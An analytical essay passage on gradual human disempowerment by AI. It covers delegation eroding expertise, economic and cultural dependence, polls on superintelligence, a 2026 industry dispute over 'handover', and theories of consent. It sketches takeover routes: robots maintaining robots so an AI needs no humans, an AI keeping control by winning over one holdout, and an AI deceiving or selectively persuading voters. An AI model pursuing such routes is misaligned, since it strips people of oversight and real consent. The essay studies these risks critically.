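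Robots that can repair other robots would be a more important sign than any increase in the number of robots. An AI with a million machines that need human mechanics would still depend on those mechanics. If a few thousand robots could maintain one another, using parts from a factory that other robots ran, that might be enough for an AI to survive without anyone's help, and it could then build more robots.

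## Control handed over by delegation, and whether that is consent

If robots eventually take over the repairs, it will probably be because power companies bought them to save money. People could lose control this way without anyone attacking or deceiving them. Companies, governments and individuals would hand decisions to AI one at a time, because it decides better or more cheaply, or because their rivals already let it decide.

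Suppose a city employs 12 officers to rule on planning applications, then starts using an AI to draft the rulings for them to check. After two years the officers have overturned only 1% of the drafts, so the city keeps three of them and sends them only the disputed cases. When those three retire, nobody with the right experience applies for their jobs. At the start, the city could have stopped using the AI within a week, but now that would take years, because the city would have to train people in a skill that nobody there still practises.

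*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes "accumulated delegation", in which individually reasonable decisions to delegate can together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and change objectives. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that people who delegate lose expertise, which makes further delegation seem rational, until they can no longer contest what the AI decides.

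### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of this route. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The second, easy to overlook because it has always been there, is that these systems need human work and thought to function, which creates an incentive to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

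Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Most people get their money by working. If AI did the work, less of that income would go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose customers to faster rivals. Students and employers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, which would speed up the shift to AI.

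People might not notice that they are handing over control, because they could be getting richer. As an invented example, suppose people direct 95% of an economy and AI systems direct 5%. If the human part grows by 3% a year and the AI part by 30%, after 20 years people will be 80% richer but direct only 15% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They also describe a worse case, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

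Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread. Beliefs that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities. An idea that AI systems could create and pass among themselves would not have that limit. This is the most speculative part of the argument, since nobody has seen a culture that could survive without people.

Governments have depended on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues extend the earlier argument about dictators with loyal machines to democracies where nobody is trying to seize power. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, write those laws and explain existing ones.

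One remedy is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. The companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying against the tax.

People could hand over control by delegating decisions to AI even if no AI wanted power, and this would still be a takeover if they could not take the decisions back. A manager who refuses to delegate does not stop the process on her own, because her company loses business to one that delegates. Her competitors would have to refuse too, which would probably require a law, and perhaps a treaty.

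### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He points out that these scenarios include plenty of feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on its use. Many of the people AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

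Jedlička expects conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, and people who have lost work or freedom because of it. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's ruling party tightly controls companies. The expectation of superhuman AI alone might provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development before it arrives. He calls this a "social singularity".

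He is probably right that the process would not be smooth, but resistance would also have to succeed to stop it. The textile workers failed after the British government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The farm labourers did better. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a government with advanced AI could predict and prevent unrest, so resistance would become harder the longer people waited.

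Differences between countries might also protect people less than Jedlička hopes. If cautious countries fall behind, people could have the least influence in the most powerful economies. He accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt interrupts them, and he does not rule out a deliberate takeover by AI.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that this kind of catastrophe is about a tenth as likely as one caused by extreme concentration of power or by AI with the wrong goals. It also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerged. If each AI did what its user wanted, voters could ask whether a policy would cost them their influence and get an honest answer.

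Honest answers would help, because people can't regulate a problem they haven't noticed. But Kulveit and colleagues don't think making each AI obedient is enough. A ministry's AI would serve the ministry and a company's AI would serve the company, and the damage would come from the combination. People also don't always fix the problems they notice. They have known for decades that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, but emissions kept rising because each country and company had reasons to keep burning them.

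Some critics question whether losing control would be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI with good goals might govern much better than selfish and incompetent humans, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), noted that aristocrats lost influence in the industrial revolution and that few people now regret it. But the aristocrats lost that influence to other humans, and kept their votes and their right to complain. Even if handing over control turned out well, that would not mean people had agreed to it.

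### What people say they would accept

Most surveys ask how people feel about AI in general, and the answers depend on the options offered. In a 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, 52% of Americans said they were "more concerned than excited", 9% said they were "more excited than concerned", and 37% chose the middle answer. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared this survey with four others and found more negative than positive views in all five. In five national polls collected in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026), between 55% and 77% said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll worded the question differently, which may explain much of that range.

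Fewer surveys cover superintelligence. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. 64% thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or not build it until it was proven safe and controllable, and only 5% wanted them to build it as fast as possible. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for Control AI, another campaign group, and 60% favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans.

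People seem even less keen on the futures that some AI developers hope for. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a poll in which Blue Rose Research showed just over 2,000 Americans visions of an AI utopia, which they did not find desirable.

Questions about AI in government produce more varied answers. In June 2025, Pew asked 5,023 American adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various activities. A majority chose no role for decisions about how to govern the country. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about cutting the number of national legislators and giving those seats to an AI. About 51% of the Europeans were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain and 75% in China, but 69% of Britons were against. Those in favour may have been expressing contempt for their politicians as much as confidence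 in AI.

Americans and Britons are unusually wary of AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. In the nine-country survey described in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026), 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. A University of Melbourne and KPMG study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. A worldwide vote on AI could therefore go differently from an American one.

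These answers are a weak guide to what people will do. Few respondents have thought much about superintelligence, so a single conversation might change their answers, as it often did in the persuasion experiments. People can also want strict rules for a technology they use every day, as Dessewffy reports many Europeans do. And hardly anyone will face the question pollsters ask. People will instead make smaller decisions, such as whether to let an AI fill in a tax return and then whether to check it.

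*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that risked distorting a person's beliefs, values or actions, for example when the AI wrote a message to the user's partner and the user sent it unchanged. It did not count deference alone as disempowering, since someone who lets an AI pick a train loses nothing important. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though they were more common in conversations about relationships. Users rated the riskier conversations more highly than others, so people may welcome some forms of dependence at the time.

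### The argument of November 2026

In late 2026, AI companies began to dispute whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry shared a "silent consensus" that machines would take growing control of governments and companies. He said that people in the industry thought this inevitable, though not necessarily good, and he urged his listeners to reject the consensus (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) reports that an employee of a large AI company said rule by a benevolent AI was not the outcome he preferred, but he could see no alternative once superintelligence existed.

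Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, according to people familiar with discussions inside the company. She also cited its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would really want AI to take over decisions that lives or safety depend on. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

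Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". Neither named Anthropic. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but often supports letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he thought would be wrong even if it were more efficient. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything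 different. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with that criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with everything Amodei had said in public and called the Axios framing uncharitable. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that readers could reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been more explicit.

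Amodei, Altman and Wang all say that AI should not govern people. This is difficult for their companies because governing consists largely of tasks. Calculating one patient's dose is a task, while deciding which of a country's patients to treat first is closer to governing, but a hospital might buy programs for both from the same supplier. If people delegate one task at a time, a company could sincerely oppose a handover of control and still sell all the programs that bring it about. Mowshowitz thinks no AI company has a plan that avoids this, and the only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

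The companies could not consent for everyone else even if they agreed. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) accuses them of deploying dangerous technology without the people's consent. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore suggests seeking that consent through an assembly of citizens, representative of humanity and independent of companies and governments, that would decide how fast AI develops.

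### Does using a service count as consent?

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that people who never expressly agreed to obey a country's laws have still tacitly consented to do so if they own land there, lodge there for a week or merely travel on its roads. By the same reasoning, people who let AI run their bank and their clinic might have accepted its authority.

David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving his country. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man does not consent to the captain's rule by staying on board, because he could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning.

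Whether people's use of AI shows that they consent to it depends on how much they would lose by stopping. Someone who dislikes an AI travel agent can book her own hotel. If every bank, employer and court worked through AI, she could refuse only by giving up her money, her job and her legal rights. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become harder to do without as more people use it, much as it is already hard to deal with the courts without a lawyer. As people come to depend on AI, their use of it therefore becomes weaker evidence of consent. People born after AI had become unavoidable would never have had a chance to refuse it.

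Silence is no better as evidence of consent unless people know that someone will treat it as agreement. The philosopher John Simmons gives the example of a chairman who proposes moving a meeting and asks whether anyone objects. His colleagues consent by saying nothing, because they know what he is asking, have time to answer, and can object easily without suffering for it. Nobody asked the residents of the city that automated its planning office whether they objected. They went along with each step and may not have heard about most of them.

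Locke held that people cannot consent to give anyone absolute power over their lives, because they do not have that power themselves. He also held that a legislature cannot transfer its power to make laws, because the people only delegated that power to it. On this view, a parliament could rightfully take an AI's advice but not let the AI make laws.

### Could a majority decide for everyone?

Locke defended majority rule partly because a group that acts as one body has to move in one direction, and it can hardly wait for everyone to agree when some members are ill, others are busy and opinions differ. But he thought the majority could bind the others only because each of them had first agreed to join the group. Humanity has never formed such a group. If everyone alive could vote and 60% chose rule by AI, more than three billion people would have refused.

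Majority rule is easier to justify when people who lose an election can campaign, win the next one and repeal the laws they dislike. A permanent handover takes that chance away from them and from everyone born later. A larger majority would overrule fewer people, but those people still could not reverse the decision.

A majority would have a much better claim to delegate power to an AI for a fixed period, say five years, if people kept the skills and physical means to end the arrangement early. Those who voted against it could then accept the result as they accept other laws. But if people really could take the power back, the AI would not have taken over. A vote can therefore most easily justify delegation that falls short of a takeover.

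### What unanimity would cost

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff thought that even a majority had no right to command the people it outvoted. His book *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) argues that people have a duty to decide for themselves what to do, so they remain free only under laws they have personally accepted. He thought the only form of government that meets this condition is a direct democracy in which everyone votes on every law and every vote must be unanimous. On his view, one person's refusal could make an AI's rule over that person illegitimate.

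Requiring unanimity protects holdouts completely, but it lets any one of them block any change. If a town of 50,000 people wants to build a flood barrier, and each resident independently has a 99.99% chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agree is less than 1%. Wolff accepted that unanimity could work only in special circumstances, and concluded that hardly any existing state has legitimate authority.

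Poland gave each member of its parliament something close to this power. From 1652 a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed, and foreign governments bribed deputies to do so. Poland abolished the rule in 1791, shortly before its neighbours divided up what was left of the country.

A unanimity rule meant to protect holdouts would also protect whatever arrangement was already in place. If everyone had to agree before letting an AI run the power grid, one refusal would stop it. But if the AI already ran the grid and everyone had to agree to take it back, the AI could keep control by winning over just one person.

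One way to limit this danger is to require more agreement to give power away than to take it back. For example, a country might require 80% of votes to let an AI control its army and only 40% to end the arrangement. Wolff would still object that the other 20% would be living under a decision they had rejected, but their fellow citizens could reverse it.

### Agreement that the AI has shaped

All these rules assume that voters have made up their own minds. Courts can set aside a contract that one side obtained by fraud, and a doctor who lies about an operation does not have the patient's consent. An AI that invented evidence to win a referendum would likewise not have the voters' consent, even if they all voted yes.

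Agreement that an AI has won without lying is harder to judge. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from AI researchers and public figures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. A persuasive AI could help produce that public support by choosing which true facts people see. Ordinary campaigners also select facts, but they face opponents with similar abilities and do not usually advise voters on everything else.

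The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that people's acceptance of a ruler's justification does not count in its favour if the ruler's power produced that acceptance. A generation that had learned its history and politics from an AI might sincerely prefer to live under it. To apply Williams's test, we would have to ask whether they would still do so if they understood how they had come to prefer it. They might, but to find out they would need sources of information that the AI did not control, and people able to understand the decisions it was making for them.
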